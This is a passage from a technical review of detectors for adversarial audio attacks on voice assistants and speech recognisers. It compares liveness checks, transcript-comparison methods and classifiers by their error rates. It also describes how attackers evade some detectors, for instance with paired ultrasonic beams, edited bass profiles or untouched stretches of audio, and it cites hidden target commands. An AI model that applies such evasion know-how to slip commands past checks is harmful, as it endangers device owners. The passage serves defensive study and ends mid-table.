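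Those results come from hardware that favours the method. The researchers surveyed popular smart speakers and found that the microphones all sit on the top surface, where the device blocks much less of the sound reaching any of them. The benign commands also came from a loudspeaker rather than people in the room. The test therefore shows that the detector separates ultrasound from ordinary sound, but a person who turns away or walks around while speaking might produce more uneven recordings.

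Roy and colleagues had already tried comparing sound levels at microphones about 7 centimetres apart, as on an Amazon Echo or Google Home. This separated attacks from speech reliably until they aimed two ultrasonic beams at the device from opposite sides, which evened out the levels, and they dropped the approach. The EarArray team tested the same evasion with two arrays facing each other across the device, each 60 centimetres from it. EarArray flagged 85.7 per cent of these attacks, and its accuracy fell to 91.1 per cent. Two other evasions, hiding the array behind an obstacle and reflecting the sound off nearby walls, left accuracy at 97.7 per cent or higher. An attacker with one loudspeaker in a pocket would have trouble arranging two synchronised beams, but someone who can plant equipment in the room could do it and would evade detection about one time in seven.

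A laser makes the signal differ even more between microphones, because a narrow beam hits one and leaves the others silent. Sugawara and colleagues therefore considered comparing microphones, and also covering them with a film that blocks a direct beam. The EarArray team expects its detector to flag lasers too, but did not test this. A beam wide enough to cover several microphones might defeat the comparison, much as two ultrasonic beams did, though it would need more power.

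### Live mouth or loudspeaker

Checking for ultrasound does not catch an attacker who plays a recording of the owner. Liveness detectors address this by deciding whether a sound came from a person or a loudspeaker, and some use a microphone array to do so. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports 99.84 per cent accuracy for one such detector on 32,780 recordings with 14 playback devices.

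*Void* (Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) uses a single audio channel. In one example, about 70 per cent of the power of a live voice lay below 1 kHz. When a phone's loudspeaker replayed a voice, the same share was spread up to about 4 kHz, because small loudspeakers boost some frequencies and distort others. Better loudspeakers keep the power at low frequencies, as a live voice does, but produce fewer sharp peaks there. Void computes 97 numbers from each clip. They consist of the coefficients of a standard model of speech and measures of how much power lies in each narrow band at low frequencies, how evenly the total builds up from low to high frequencies, and where the peaks are. A support vector machine then classifies the clip as live or replayed. The whole process takes 35 milliseconds and uses about two megabytes of memory.

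Speed mattered because engineers at a large company with its own voice assistant had told the researchers that a delay of 100 milliseconds would rule a detector out. They considered an equal error rate of around 10 per cent or below usable. At 10 per cent, the household in the earlier examples would get three false alarms a day. Ahmed and colleagues give an example with fewer false alarms, based on research that found about 90 per cent of people who use assistants on phones give fewer than 20 commands a month. If Void wrongly rejected 5 per cent of commands, those people would get about five false alarms in five months. The researchers suggest asking the user for a spoken password after each alarm.

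Void's equal error rate was 0.3 per cent on its developers' own data and 11.6 per cent on a public set. The developers collected 10,209 live commands from 120 people, replayed them through 15 devices and recorded the playback on 12, at distances of 15, 130 and 260 centimetres, which gave 244,964 attacks. They split the clips at random into ten parts and tested on each in turn, so the same people and loudspeakers could appear in both training and test data.

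The public set came from the 2017 ASVspoof contest for detecting replayed speech. It has 18,030 clips, and its 26 playback devices include studio equipment that distorts very little. Ahmed and colleagues followed the contest's rules, training on 4,724 clips and testing on 13,306 from other people. Adding a second, simple model lowered the error rate to 8.7 per cent, while the contest's winner had reached 6.7 per cent with a much heavier system. For our household, an error rate of 0.3 per cent means a false alarm every 11 days, and 11.6 per cent means three or four a day.

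The researchers also tested Void on voices and loudspeakers it was not trained on, using 20 men and one model of loudspeaker for training. It flagged all the replays of 20 other men through the same loudspeaker, and 96.4 per cent when the new voices were women's. When women's voices came through two unfamiliar loudspeakers, it flagged 82.1 per cent. The equal error rate in that last test was 4.8 per cent, so a better-placed threshold would have caught about 95 per cent of the attacks while flagging 4.8 per cent of live commands. To know where to move the threshold, a company would first need to collect recordings from the new voices and loudspeakers.

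The table gives Void's results on other kinds of attack, using a version trained on the team's own data.

| Attack | Clips | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mangled speech | 1,250 | 99.7% |
| Commands on ultrasound, aimed at an Echo Dot | 311 | 100% |
| Replays while two people chat nearby | 3,600 | 98.2% |
| Synthetic voices through four loudspeakers | 15,446 | 90.2% |
| Replays with bass raised and higher frequencies lowered | 350 | 89.1% |
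| Replays with a strong bass boost and nothing above 1 kHz | 430 | 86.3% |

None of these rows has a matching false positive rate, so the table shows how the attacks compare with each other but not how Void would behave in a home. The result for ultrasound is encouraging because Void was not designed for it. The microphone's distortion seems similar enough to a loudspeaker's for Void to detect it. Detection also depends on loudspeaker quality. In the public set, Void caught 95.1 per cent of replays through one studio loudspeaker and 81.1 per cent through another.

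The last two rows show the tests against an informed attacker. The researchers used ordinary sound-editing software to give replayed clips the power pattern of a live voice, which they found difficult because a loudspeaker adds its own distortion after the editing. But they edited the clips by hand, following two recipes, and a program that kept adjusting a clip until Void's score fell would be a harder test. Ahmed and colleagues accept that an attacker could exploit the classifier's mathematics in this way, though they say it would take strong signal processing expertise. Some of the bass-boosted clips might not have worked as commands at all, because removing everything above 1 kHz blurs many consonants.

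Other liveness checks use more evidence but require more from the user. Ahmed and colleagues describe VoiceLive, which uses a phone's two microphones to work out where in the mouth and throat each speech sound forms. It had an equal error rate of 1 per cent with 12 participants, but only works when the phone is close to the mouth. Another system detects the magnet in a loudspeaker, and requires the user to move the phone along a set path while saying a passphrase. A third compares the sound with vibrations that a pair of glasses picks up from the wearer's body. For smart speakers, the EarArray team describe a sonar system by Lee and colleagues that tracks the user's position and checks that the command comes from the same direction. The team expect it to fail if the attacker is nearby and moving.

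### A device's own playback and broadcasts

Unwanted commands are easier to handle when they come from the assistant's own loudspeaker than from an unknown one, because the device already has a copy of the signal. It can subtract that copy from what the microphone picks up, or ignore a wake word that appears in both. Neither method requires recognising distortion. The measures on Echo devices were evidently incomplete when Esposito and colleagues made the devices obey commands in their own playback, a flaw that Amazon rated as medium severity.

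If a company has an advertisement or programme in advance, it can store its acoustic fingerprint, a compact summary of which frequencies are strong at each moment. The company's devices can then ignore any wake word that matches the fingerprint. For live television, a server could look for the same clip arriving from many homes at once. Either method could prevent accidents like those caused by the Xbox commercial and the dollhouse report, but not an attack that uses a recording made for one victim, because there is nothing to match the recording against.

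A liveness detector could cover both cases without a list of known recordings. Ahmed and colleagues argue that smart speakers need one because televisions and music produce far more loudspeaker sound in a home than attackers do. If ignoring a television also counts as a success, real alarms are no longer as rare as one in a million commands, so a larger share of the detector's alarms would be correct. The owner also benefits even if nobody ever attacks. However, the detector would also reject users who speak through a speech synthesiser because of a disability, and anyone who deliberately has one device give orders to another. These users would need a way to turn the detector off, and would lose its protection when they did.

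### Attacks without a physical trace

A perturbation hidden in a song leaves none of the traces that ultrasound and laser attacks do. The loudspeaker plays it at ordinary frequencies, all the microphones record it at similar levels, and the squared term in the microphones' response is negligible. LipRead and EarArray therefore cannot detect it, however accurate they are against the attacks they were built for.

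Void would probably flag the song because it comes from a loudspeaker, but it would flag the unaltered song as well. That is acceptable if the assistant should obey only live people. Void does not help when the user wants the assistant to listen to a loudspeaker, for instance to name a piece of music or take notes on a conference call. The live request and the adversarial audio then reach the microphone together, and detecting that part of the sound came from a loudspeaker does not show whether it contains a hidden command.

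When a file goes straight to an audio-language model, there is often no physical source to check. Nobody plays the sound in a room, there is usually no set of microphone channels to compare, and a synthetic voice or studio recording is as normal in an uploaded podcast as a live voice. Running Void on the file would at most show whether someone had recorded it from a loudspeaker. Physical traces help only if the attack happened while a microphone was recording, for example if someone aimed ultrasound at a phone during a meeting and a model later summarised the recording. Even then, the rumble below 50 Hz has to survive in the file, and a traditional telephone line would remove it because it carries nothing below about 300 Hz.

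## Detectors that alter the audio and compare transcripts

A perturbation leaves no physical trace, but it is fragile. An attacker's program adjusts thousands of audio samples until one particular recogniser outputs the chosen words, then usually makes the perturbation as quiet as possible while keeping it effective. Rounding the samples or removing part of the frequency range is often enough to make the attacker's words disappear from the transcript. Recognisers can usually still transcribe ordinary speech after the same changes, because developers train them on imperfect recordings.

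In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) measured how rounding audio samples affects adversarial and benign clips of one-word commands such as "yes" and "stop". Without rounding, their attack succeeded against a small recognition model 84 per cent of the time. Rounding every sample to the nearest multiple of 256, on a scale from -32,768 to 32,767, cut that to 2.1 per cent, and the model gave the original word for 63.8 per cent of the adversarial clips. The model's accuracy on benign clips fell only from 89.2 to 89.0 per cent.

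A detector can use this difference by transcribing a clip twice, with and without a small change, and raising an alarm if the transcripts disagree. The results below come from tests in which the attacker did not know about the detector. An attacker who knows about it can design audio that gives the same transcript both times.

### The rule and a worked example

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, give the standard form of the rule. Here x is the incoming clip, g(x) the altered clip, C the recogniser and t the threshold:

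flag x if CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > t

CER is the character error rate:

CER(a, b) = edits needed to turn a into b / length of the longer transcript

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character, and spaces count as characters.

Suppose a user says "open the door" and the recogniser transcribes it correctly. The detector alters the clip, and the second transcript reads "open the doors". The second transcript has one inserted letter and is 14 characters long, so the character error rate is 1/14, or about 0.07.

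Now suppose an attacker plays a recording of someone saying "turn it up", perturbed so that the recogniser outputs "open the door". The alteration destroys the perturbation, and the second transcript reads "turn it up". Changing "open" to "turn" takes three edits, "the" to "it" takes three and "door" to "up" takes four. Ten edits over the 13 characters of "open the door" give a rate of 0.77, so any threshold between 0.07 and 0.77 would separate the two clips.

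The rule works poorly when the hidden command resembles the words in the recording. If a perturbation turns "lock the door" into "unlock the door", the transcripts differ by two characters out of 15. The rate is therefore 0.13 even if the alteration removes the perturbation completely, and a threshold low enough to catch this would also flag many benign commands. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2019), in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, accept that their transcript-comparing detector would probably fail in such cases. They argue that it still takes away much of the attacker's freedom, because the attacker can no longer hide an arbitrary command in an arbitrary recording.

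### WaveGuard's five alterations

Hussain and colleagues tried five alterations, three of which discard detail. Quantization rounds each sample to 6 bits, which leaves 64 possible levels instead of 65,536. If the levels are evenly spaced, they are 1,024 units apart, while Carlini and Wagner's attack moves each sample by at most 100 units, so rounding removes most of the perturbation. Downsampling keeps 6,000 of the 16,000 samples in each second and estimates the rest, which removes everything above 3 kHz. Filtering turns down frequencies that are more than one and a half times the typical centre of the clip's frequencies or less than a tenth of it.

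These three alterations return a rough copy of the original waveform, so a large enough perturbation can survive them. The other two discard the waveform and build a new one from a description of the speech.

One alteration converts the clip to a mel spectrogram and back into sound. A mel spectrogram is a chart of how much energy lies in each frequency band at each moment, with the bands spaced roughly as human hearing separates pitches. WaveGuard uses 80 bands. The chart omits phase, the exact timing of the waves within each band, so the program has to estimate it to rebuild the sound. The new clip keeps the speech, but its samples differ from the original throughout. Hussain and colleagues found that the phase estimates distort the sound enough to change the features a recogniser computes from it. This matters because many recognisers also start by computing a mel spectrogram, so a perturbation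 might survive if the features stayed the same.

The other uses linear predictive coding, an old technique for compressing speech. It treats the voice as a source of sound, the vocal cords, passing through a filter, the throat and mouth. Each sample x(n) is predicted from the 20 before it, with a remainder e(n):

x(n) = a₁x(n−1) + a₂x(n−2) + … + a₂₀x(n−20) + e(n)

For each 25-millisecond stretch, the program finds the coefficients a₁ to a₂₀ that make the remainder as small as possible. It keeps the coefficients and replaces the remainder with random noise. The rebuilt speech should sound something like a whisper, with recognisable vowels and consonants but no melody. A perturbation remains in the rebuilt audio only if it changes the coefficients, which means changing the speech sounds.

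An alteration must be strong enough to disrupt the adversarial perturbation but weak enough to preserve the speech. Hussain and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's attack to find the best strength for each alteration, and most worked poorly at both the weakest and strongest settings. Converting the audio to a mel spectrogram and back worked over a wide range of settings, possibly because estimating the phase disturbs the clip regardless of the number of mel bands.

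### What WaveGuard detected

The benign audio was the first 100 test clips in Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recordings by volunteers. The researchers made an adversarial version of each clip with each of four attacks:

- Carlini and Wagner's attack on the DeepSpeech recogniser, which succeeded every time.
- A masked attack by Qin and colleagues on Google's Lingvo recogniser, which hides the perturbation beneath louder sounds in the recording. It also succeeded every time.
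- A version of the masked attack trained on simulated rooms so that it would survive echoes, which succeeded 47 per cent of the time.
- A universal attack, in which one fixed perturbation garbles the transcript of almost any clip. DeepSpeech's transcript changed by a character error rate of more than 0.5 in 81 per cent of cases.

For the first three, the target was one of four phrases, such as "hey google cancel my medical appointment" or "browse to evil dot com". The researchers chose the detection threshold using a separate set of 50 adversarial and benign clips. The table gives AUC followed by accuracy.

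| Alteration | Carlini and Wagner | Masked | Simulated rooms | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% | 0.91, 88% |
| Quantization | 0.99, 98.5% | 1.00, 99% | 0.93, 95% | 0.92, 88% |
| Filtering | 1.00, 99.5% | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% | 0.92, 86% |
| Mel spectrogram | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% | 0.97, 92% |
| Linear predictive coding | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% | 0.91, 83% |

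The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem because every column uses the same 100 benign recordings. Zero false alarms on 100 clips is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 3 per cent. At 3 per cent, a household that gives 30 commands a day would get nearly one false alarm daily.

The universal attack is harder to detect because it has no target phrase. The first transcript is already garbled, and the altered clip may produce similar nonsense. The attack also hardly changed the transcripts of 19 of the 100 universal clips. A detector that flagged only the 81 successful clips would be 90.5 per cent accurate, about the same as WaveGuard. The lower scores in this column matter less for hidden commands, because a garbled transcript contains no specific command for an assistant to follow.

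The detector has to run the recogniser twice, and although the runs can overlap, the second cannot start until the alteration is finished. On Hussain and colleagues' processor, quantization took 1 millisecond, filtering 35, downsampling 148, the mel spectrogram 569 and linear predictive coding 781. Void's designers consulted engineers who would have rejected any detector that added 100 milliseconds, so only quantization and filtering would have met that limit on this hardware. Hussain and colleagues still recommend the mel spectrogram for assistants, because it caught the most attacks at very low false positive rates when the attacker knew about the detector.

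### A larger test with more false alarms

Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, used the same rule with a different alteration. They added a little random noise to each clip, then removed it with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to turn noise into clean sound. This is meant to remove the perturbation along with the noise. Two rounds of noise were enough to stop every attack from producing its target phrase.

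Their larger dataset drew on the same public collection. It had 900 benign clips and an adversarial version of each, made with Carlini and Wagner's attack on a later release of DeepSpeech. They used a tenth of the clips to choose a threshold of 0.57 and tested on the rest.

| Clip length | Attacks flagged | Benign clips flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 seconds | 98% | 24% | 0.92 |
| 3–4 seconds | 94% | 19% | 0.90 |
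| 6–7 seconds | 96% | 23% | 0.89 |

At these rates, a household would get around six or seven false alarms a day. Kühne and colleagues emphasise the high true positive rate because they want to catch every attack, but few people would keep an assistant that flagged one in five commands.

The alteration damages ordinary speech too much. DeepSpeech got about 86 per cent of characters right on the longer benign clips before the alteration and 65 per cent after it. Kühne and colleagues give margins of error that round to zero, but these describe variation between repeated runs. Each row of results uses about 270 benign clips, so chance in the choice of clips could move the false positive rate by five percentage points either way, which is too little to change the conclusion. The detector also took between 2.2 and 8.4 seconds per clip on a consumer graphics card.

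The gap between WaveGuard's 100 per cent and these figures probably comes mostly from the alteration, but the choice of clips may matter too. Yang and colleagues found that downsampling to 8 kHz nearly quadrupled DeepSpeech's errors on benign clips from LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook readings, but raised them by only 13 per cent on clips from Common Voice.

### Comparing the start of a clip with the whole

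Yang and colleagues' own detector changes only the length of the clip. A recogniser uses the surrounding sound to work out each word, and an attacker computes the perturbation for the whole recording. Cutting the recording in half therefore removes context that the perturbation depends on.

The temporal-dependency test transcribes the first half of a recording on its own and compares the result with the same length of text from the start of the full transcript. In one example, the full transcript of a benign clip was "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and the first half alone gave "then good bye said the raps", which differs in one word out of six. A recording of the same kind, altered to fool the system, was transcribed as "this is an adversarial example". Its first half alone gave "thes on adequate", which matches none of the first three words of the full transcript.

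The test had an AUC of 0.936 on Common Voice clips and 0.930 on LibriSpeech clips against Carlini and Wagner's attack when it measured distance by word error rate, which counts changed words instead of characters. The clips averaged about four seconds. Using the first four-fifths of each clip and the character error rate raised the AUC to as much as 0.969. A small neural network trained directly on adversarial and benign clips as a baseline reached only 0.712 and 0.645.

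The test also flagged every clip the team tried from CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in popular songs. The team gives no false positive rate for unaltered songs. A recogniser's transcript of singing over a band is probably unstable even without an attack, so the test may flag many ordinary songs too.

### Adding noise until the answer changes

Comparing transcripts is crude when the recogniser can output only one of ten words, because the two answers either match or don't. Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, get a finer score by measuring how much noise it takes to change the answer. Their program adds random noise of up to 50 units per sample and runs the model again. It then raises the limit to 100 units, 150 and so on until the answer changes. The limit at which the answer changes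 is the flooding score, and a low score indicates an attack.

The noise can cover all frequencies or one of four bands, each 2,000 Hz wide. Noise below 2,000 Hz, where most of the information in speech lies, worked better than noise in the higher bands. The best version fed all five scores to a classifier trained on 816 adversarial and 900 benign clips.

On a further 856 adversarial and 900 benign clips, the classifier had a precision of 91.8 per cent and a recall of 93.5 per cent. That implies about 70 false alarms on the benign clips, or 8 per cent of them. The adversarial clips all came from one black-box attack on a small model of one-word commands. The method is slow, since it may need to run the model dozens of times for each band.

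### A retest on other recognisers

*DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) retested the temporal-dependency test and noise flooding as baselines for its own detector. The tests used seven recognisers in English, Italian, German and Mandarin, with 100 benign clips of up to five seconds and 100 adversarial clips for each attack. The table shows average AUC over the seven recognisers.

| Attack and benign audio | Temporal dependency | Noise flooding |
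|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, clean speech | 0.953 | 0.896 |
| Carlini and Wagner, noisy speech | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| Masked, clean speech | 0.959 | 0.902 |
| White-box garbling, clean speech | 0.743 | 0.796 |
| Black-box garbling by trial and error, clean speech | 0.550 | 0.594 |
| Removal of some frequencies, clean speech | 0.783 | 0.816 |

The first three rows support the premise for targeted attacks on newer recognisers and other languages. However, an AUC of about 0.95 does not show how many attacks a detector catches when it flags few benign clips. Pizarro and colleagues set thresholds aiming for a false positive rate of at most 1 per cent. On targeted attacks, temporal dependency then had an average accuracy of 86.7 per cent and flagged 3 per cent of benign clips, while noise flooding had an average accuracy of 85.0 per cent and flagged 1 per cent. These figures imply that temporal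 dependency caught only about 76 per cent of attacks and noise flooding about 71 per cent.

The attacks in the lower half of the table aim only to spoil the transcript. The trial-and-error attack is in the same family as the one noise flooding was built to detect, but it changed fewer than half the words when used on whole sentences. Attacked and normal transcripts differed so little that both detectors did little better than chance.

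### Comparing several recognisers

A detector can also compare different recognisers' transcripts of the same unaltered audio. MVP-Ears, by Zeng and colleagues, is named after multiversion programming, in which separate teams write the same program so that the versions are unlikely to share a flaw. It sends each clip to the assistant's own recogniser and at least one other. In one of their examples, a person says "I wish you wouldn't" and the targeted recogniser, DeepSpeech 0.1.0, outputs "a sight for sore eyes". The next version of DeepSpeech outputs "I wish you live", while Google's and Amazon's cloud services transcribe the sentence correctly.

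MVP-Ears converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation, so that "wood" and "would" count as the same. It then scores the similarity of the codes from 0 to 1 and passes the scores to a support vector machine, the kind of classifier that Void and EarArray use. The test set had 2,400 benign LibriSpeech clips and 2,400 adversarial clips. Of the adversarial clips, 1,800 came from Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack and 600 from a black-box attack that can insert only two words.

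With all three extra recognisers, accuracy was 99.88 per cent, or one false alarm and five missed attacks in 4,800 clips. With just one, it was between 98.9 and 99.7 per cent. Even DeepSpeech 0.1.1, which is nearly identical to the target, gave 99.56 per cent as the only extra recogniser. Running it in parallel added 65 milliseconds to an average transcription time of 8.8 seconds.

The best false positive rate in this group of detectors is one in 2,400, which would mean a false alarm about every 80 days for the household. To reach that rate, the detector must be trained on examples of the attacks. When the researchers set a threshold from benign clips alone, allowing up to 5 per cent false alarms, the detector still caught at least 99.8 per cent of attacks but flagged between 3.9 and 4.8 per cent of benign clips, which would mean more than one false alarm a day.

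The approach relies on an attack failing against at least one of the recognisers. That was a fair assumption in 2019, when Zeng and colleagues could not make attacks that worked on two recognisers at once. Changing a single setting in Kaldi, another open recogniser, was also enough to defeat CommanderSong. But Hussain and colleagues describe a later attack, Devil's Whisper, in which commands hidden in music worked on assistants from Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

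Zeng and colleagues prepared for attacks that fool several recognisers by inventing similarity scores for them, without making any audio. A detector trained only on real attacks caught between 30 and 65 per cent of the imaginary attacks that fooled three of the four recognisers. A detector trained instead on imaginary attacks of that kind had an accuracy of 97.2 per cent on them and caught all the real attacks, but its false positive rate was 3.5 per cent.

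### Noise, accents, short commands and echoes

Background noise can undermine these detectors because it can make a benign transcript as unstable as an adversarial one. In Pizarro's retest, adding recorded noise and echoes to the benign clips lowered the average AUC of temporal dependency only slightly, but its AUC on an Italian recogniser fell to 0.824. Noise flooding improved, perhaps because adding a little noise changes an already noisy recording less.

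One test suggests that MVP-Ears would perform much worse in a loud room. Zeng and colleagues added ordinary noise to 118 benign recordings to create examples of attacks that only spoil the transcript. The noise had four times the power of the speech, but people could still make out the words. MVP-Ears flagged more than 90 per cent of these clips. The researchers count this as a success, but it would mean a false alarm for almost every command a user gave next to a loud extractor fan.

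Accents probably cause a milder version of the same problem. The studies here do not compare false alarms between accents, and all the speakers in the 118 recordings had US accents. Zeng and colleagues' results provide indirect evidence. When they used Kaldi as the extra recogniser, accuracy fell below 80 per cent because Kaldi transcribed benign speech badly. If one of the recognisers transcribes a Glaswegian accent badly, the detector would be less accurate for a Glaswegian user in much the same way, even if its average false positive rate was very low. However, recognition errors and false alarms are only loosely linked. In Pizarro's retest, temporal dependency did worst on the Italian recogniser, which got 15.7 per cent of words wrong, but did very well on a German one that got 8.7 per cent wrong.

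Very short commands give the detector little text to compare. If the altered version of "no" is transcribed as "go", the character error rate is 0.5, and if "on" becomes "off" it is 0.67, which is above Kühne's threshold. Yang and colleagues left one-second commands out of their evaluation of temporal dependency because cutting a word in half removes hardly any context. This is a problem for assistants because people use short commands such as "stop", "yes" and "unlock". An assistant could skip the check for harmless short commands and ask the user to repeat the others as a full sentence.

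As expected, the attack trained on simulated rooms was more stable under WaveGuard's alterations than the plain masked attack, but its transcripts still changed much more than those of benign speech. Quantization was the least accurate at detecting it, probably because an attack needs a larger perturbation to work despite echoes, and rounding removes only small ones. Four of the five alterations still separated it perfectly from benign speech, but the test used only 100 clips, and more than half of the attacks had failed to produce the target phrase even before any alteration.

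Other attacks have survived mild alterations. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that its attacks had "a certain degree of robustness" to MP3 compression, 8-bit quantization and resampling at 12 kHz, all gentler than WaveGuard's settings. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) changes the features of the speech and then rebuilds the sound. On the smallest version of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser, it still caused a word error rate of 54.75 per cent after WaveGuard processed the audio. That rate measures only how wrong the words were, so comparing the transcripts from before and after processing might still have raised an alarm if the wrong words had changed.

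Attacks played aloud may be easier to detect because the room has already weakened the perturbation. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) applied noise reduction to attacks on an audio-language model. As files, the attacks still worked 70 per cent of the time at the default setting, but they never worked after being recorded on an iPhone. Attacks uploaded as files may therefore be harder to detect with this method than attacks played aloud.

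## Detectors that classify the signal or the recogniser's outputs

Detectors that compare transcripts must run a recogniser at least twice, and a one-word command leaves them little text to compare. Some detectors avoid these problems by classifying the sound before it reaches the recogniser. Others examine the probabilities that the recogniser computes while producing a transcript. Many of these detectors are trained on examples of attacks, so they may have learned a property that all adversarial audio shares, or only features specific to the attacks in the training set. The best way to find out is to test them on attacks left out of training.

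### Training a classifier on the sound

In 2016 Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier to separate their mangled commands from normal speech and reported 99.8 per cent accuracy. Mangled speech is fairly easy to detect because it sounds like noise even to a person, and Void also caught nearly all of it. A faint perturbation gives a classifier much less evidence.

Samizade, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition*, tried to detect perturbations with a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images. They described each short frame of a clip with 40 numbers that summarise the shape of its spectrum, much like the numbers a recogniser computes. They placed the frames side by side to form a grid that the network can process like an image. The network slides very small filters over the grid to pick up local irregularities.

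The team made two sets of attacks. For the white-box set, they used Carlini and Wagner's attack to hide each of three phrases, such as "open all doors", in 300 Common Voice recordings, which gave 900 attacks. For the black-box set, they used the trial-and-error attack that noise flooding was built to detect to turn 200 one-word commands into each of nine other words. Each set had as many benign clips as attacks, and the training and test attacks came from different recordings.

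| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | White-box | 99.3% |
| White-box | Black-box | 82.1% |
| Black-box | Black-box | 98.4% |
| Black-box | White-box | 48.8% |
| Both | White-box | 95.5% |
| Both | Black-box | 96.4% |

The network trained only on black-box attacks did no better than chance on white-box attacks. According to Samizade and colleagues, white-box perturbations are very small but have distinctive patterns, while black-box ones are larger and look more like everyday noise. Learning to detect one kind therefore does little to help a network detect the other.

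The same network stayed more than 99 per cent accurate when the team left all attacks with a short, medium or long target phrase out of training and tested on those. The detector would therefore probably catch attacks made by running a published program with a new command, but might miss attacks made with a new program.

Training on both attacks closes the gap but lowers accuracy on white-box attacks from 99.3 to 95.5 per cent. If the errors divide evenly between missed attacks and false alarms, the household that gives 30 commands a day would go from one false alarm every five days to more than one a day. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022), a survey, criticises detectors of this kind for needing a separate classifier for each threat, which takes time and memory. It gives this network's accuracy as approximately 100 per cent, which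 is true only for attacks that the network was trained on.

A detector presented in 2022 uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It cuts a spectrogram into patches, labels each with its position and compares each patch with the others, so it can relate sounds that are far apart in the clip. Its designers report accuracy above 96.5 per cent against white-box and black-box attacks and in noisy conditions. They call its results on unknown attacks satisfactory but give no figure, which makes the claim hard to interpret, since the convolutional network's results on unfamiliar attacks ranged from 48.8 to 82.1 per cent.

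### Naming the attack

In *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*, Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021) trained a network built to recognise speakers, which condenses a recording into a short list of numbers, to identify the method that had altered a clip. The training attacks targeted a system that identifies speakers. The network named the right method, out of eight, or correctly called a clip benign, 90.2 per cent of the time.

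The detector wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of benign clips. On a different collection of recordings, with the same eight methods, it wrongly flagged 5.9 per cent, so the change in recordings alone may have raised the false positive rate about fivefold.

The network did worse on attacks against a speech recogniser. It identified the attack method correctly only 5 per cent of the time and classed about half the attacked clips as benign. The team then retrained the network's last stage on 100 clips from the speech recogniser test, but the new version labelled 69 per cent of benign clips as attacks.

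A related network, which the team trained to estimate how loud the perturbation was, transferred better. It classed 82 per cent of the speech recogniser's benign clips correctly, and for more than 88 per cent of the louder attacks it estimated the ratio of speech to perturbation to within 10 decibels. Different attack methods have loudness in common, which may explain why this worked. But the network classed 76 per cent of the quietest attacks as benign, and misclassifying 18 per cent of benign clips would mean five or six false alarms a day for the household.

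Villalba and colleagues also left every Carlini and Wagner attack out of training and tested whether the system could detect that a clip contained an unfamiliar attack. The equal error rate was 37.3 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. The abstract's lower figure of about 19 per cent comes from a test that used only attack clips, which the system had to sort into familiar and unfamiliar attacks. An assistant would not know beforehand that a clip was an attack.

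### Listening for noise in the pauses

A detector trained without examples of attacks cannot learn their fingerprints. *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (Chen, 2022) describes one such detector, MEH-FEST ("minimum energy in high frequencies for short time"). Chen designed it for speaker verification, which checks that a voice belongs to the owner, and not for speech recognition. It looks for FAKEBOB, a black-box attack that perturbs a stranger's recording until the system accepts it as the owner's.

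MEH-FEST relies on speech having little energy at high frequencies and almost none there during pauses. FAKEBOB's perturbation resembles white noise, spread fairly evenly over time and frequency, so it adds measurable high-frequency energy to pauses even when a listener cannot notice it.

The program cuts a clip into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. In each window it adds up the energy above a chosen frequency, for instance 7 kHz in a recording that goes up to 8 kHz, and keeps the smallest total, E. It raises an alarm if:

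E > D, where D = mean + 3 × standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from the values of E for a batch of trusted benign recordings. Taking the smallest total means the program doesn't have to find the pauses, because the quietest window is almost certainly in one. In Chen's example, E was 0.0000077 for the original recording and 0.0019 for the adversarial version, about 250 times higher.

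Chen reports no false alarms, and miss rates of 0.053 and 0 per cent on two types of speaker verification system. Each check takes at most 3.4 milliseconds, which is fast enough for an assistant. However, Chen assumes that the benign and attacked recordings start with similar levels of background noise. A hissing headset or a loud extractor fan adds high-frequency energy to every window, including pauses, and could trigger an alarm on every command. An ordinary telephone line carries nothing near 7 kHz, so an attack made by phone would have no energy there to measure.

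The threshold uses no information about any attack, but the design assumes that the perturbation fills the pauses. That is probably true of Carlini and Wagner's attack on speech recognisers. Zong, Chow and colleagues (2022) point out in *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that a fixed limit on how much each sample may change leaves audible noise in the quiet parts of a clip. A masked attack keeps its perturbation beneath louder sounds, so MEH-FEST might well miss it. Chen also found that an attacker who knows the method can leave one short stretch of the clip untouched.

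### What the recogniser's probabilities reveal

DistriBlock, which Pizarro and colleagues compared with noise flooding and temporal dependency, uses the recogniser's uncertainty to detect attacks. At each time step, a modern recogniser assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A token may be a letter or a fragment of a word, and the recognisers tested had vocabularies of 32 to 21,128 tokens. A search procedure then turns these probabilities into a transcript. The researchers expected a perturbation to make the recogniser less certain, even if it outputs the attacker's words.

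Suppose a recogniser has just four tokens. The table gives two invented distributions for the same moment in a clip.

| | "o" | "a" | "u" | "e" | Median | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Uncertain | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.85 |

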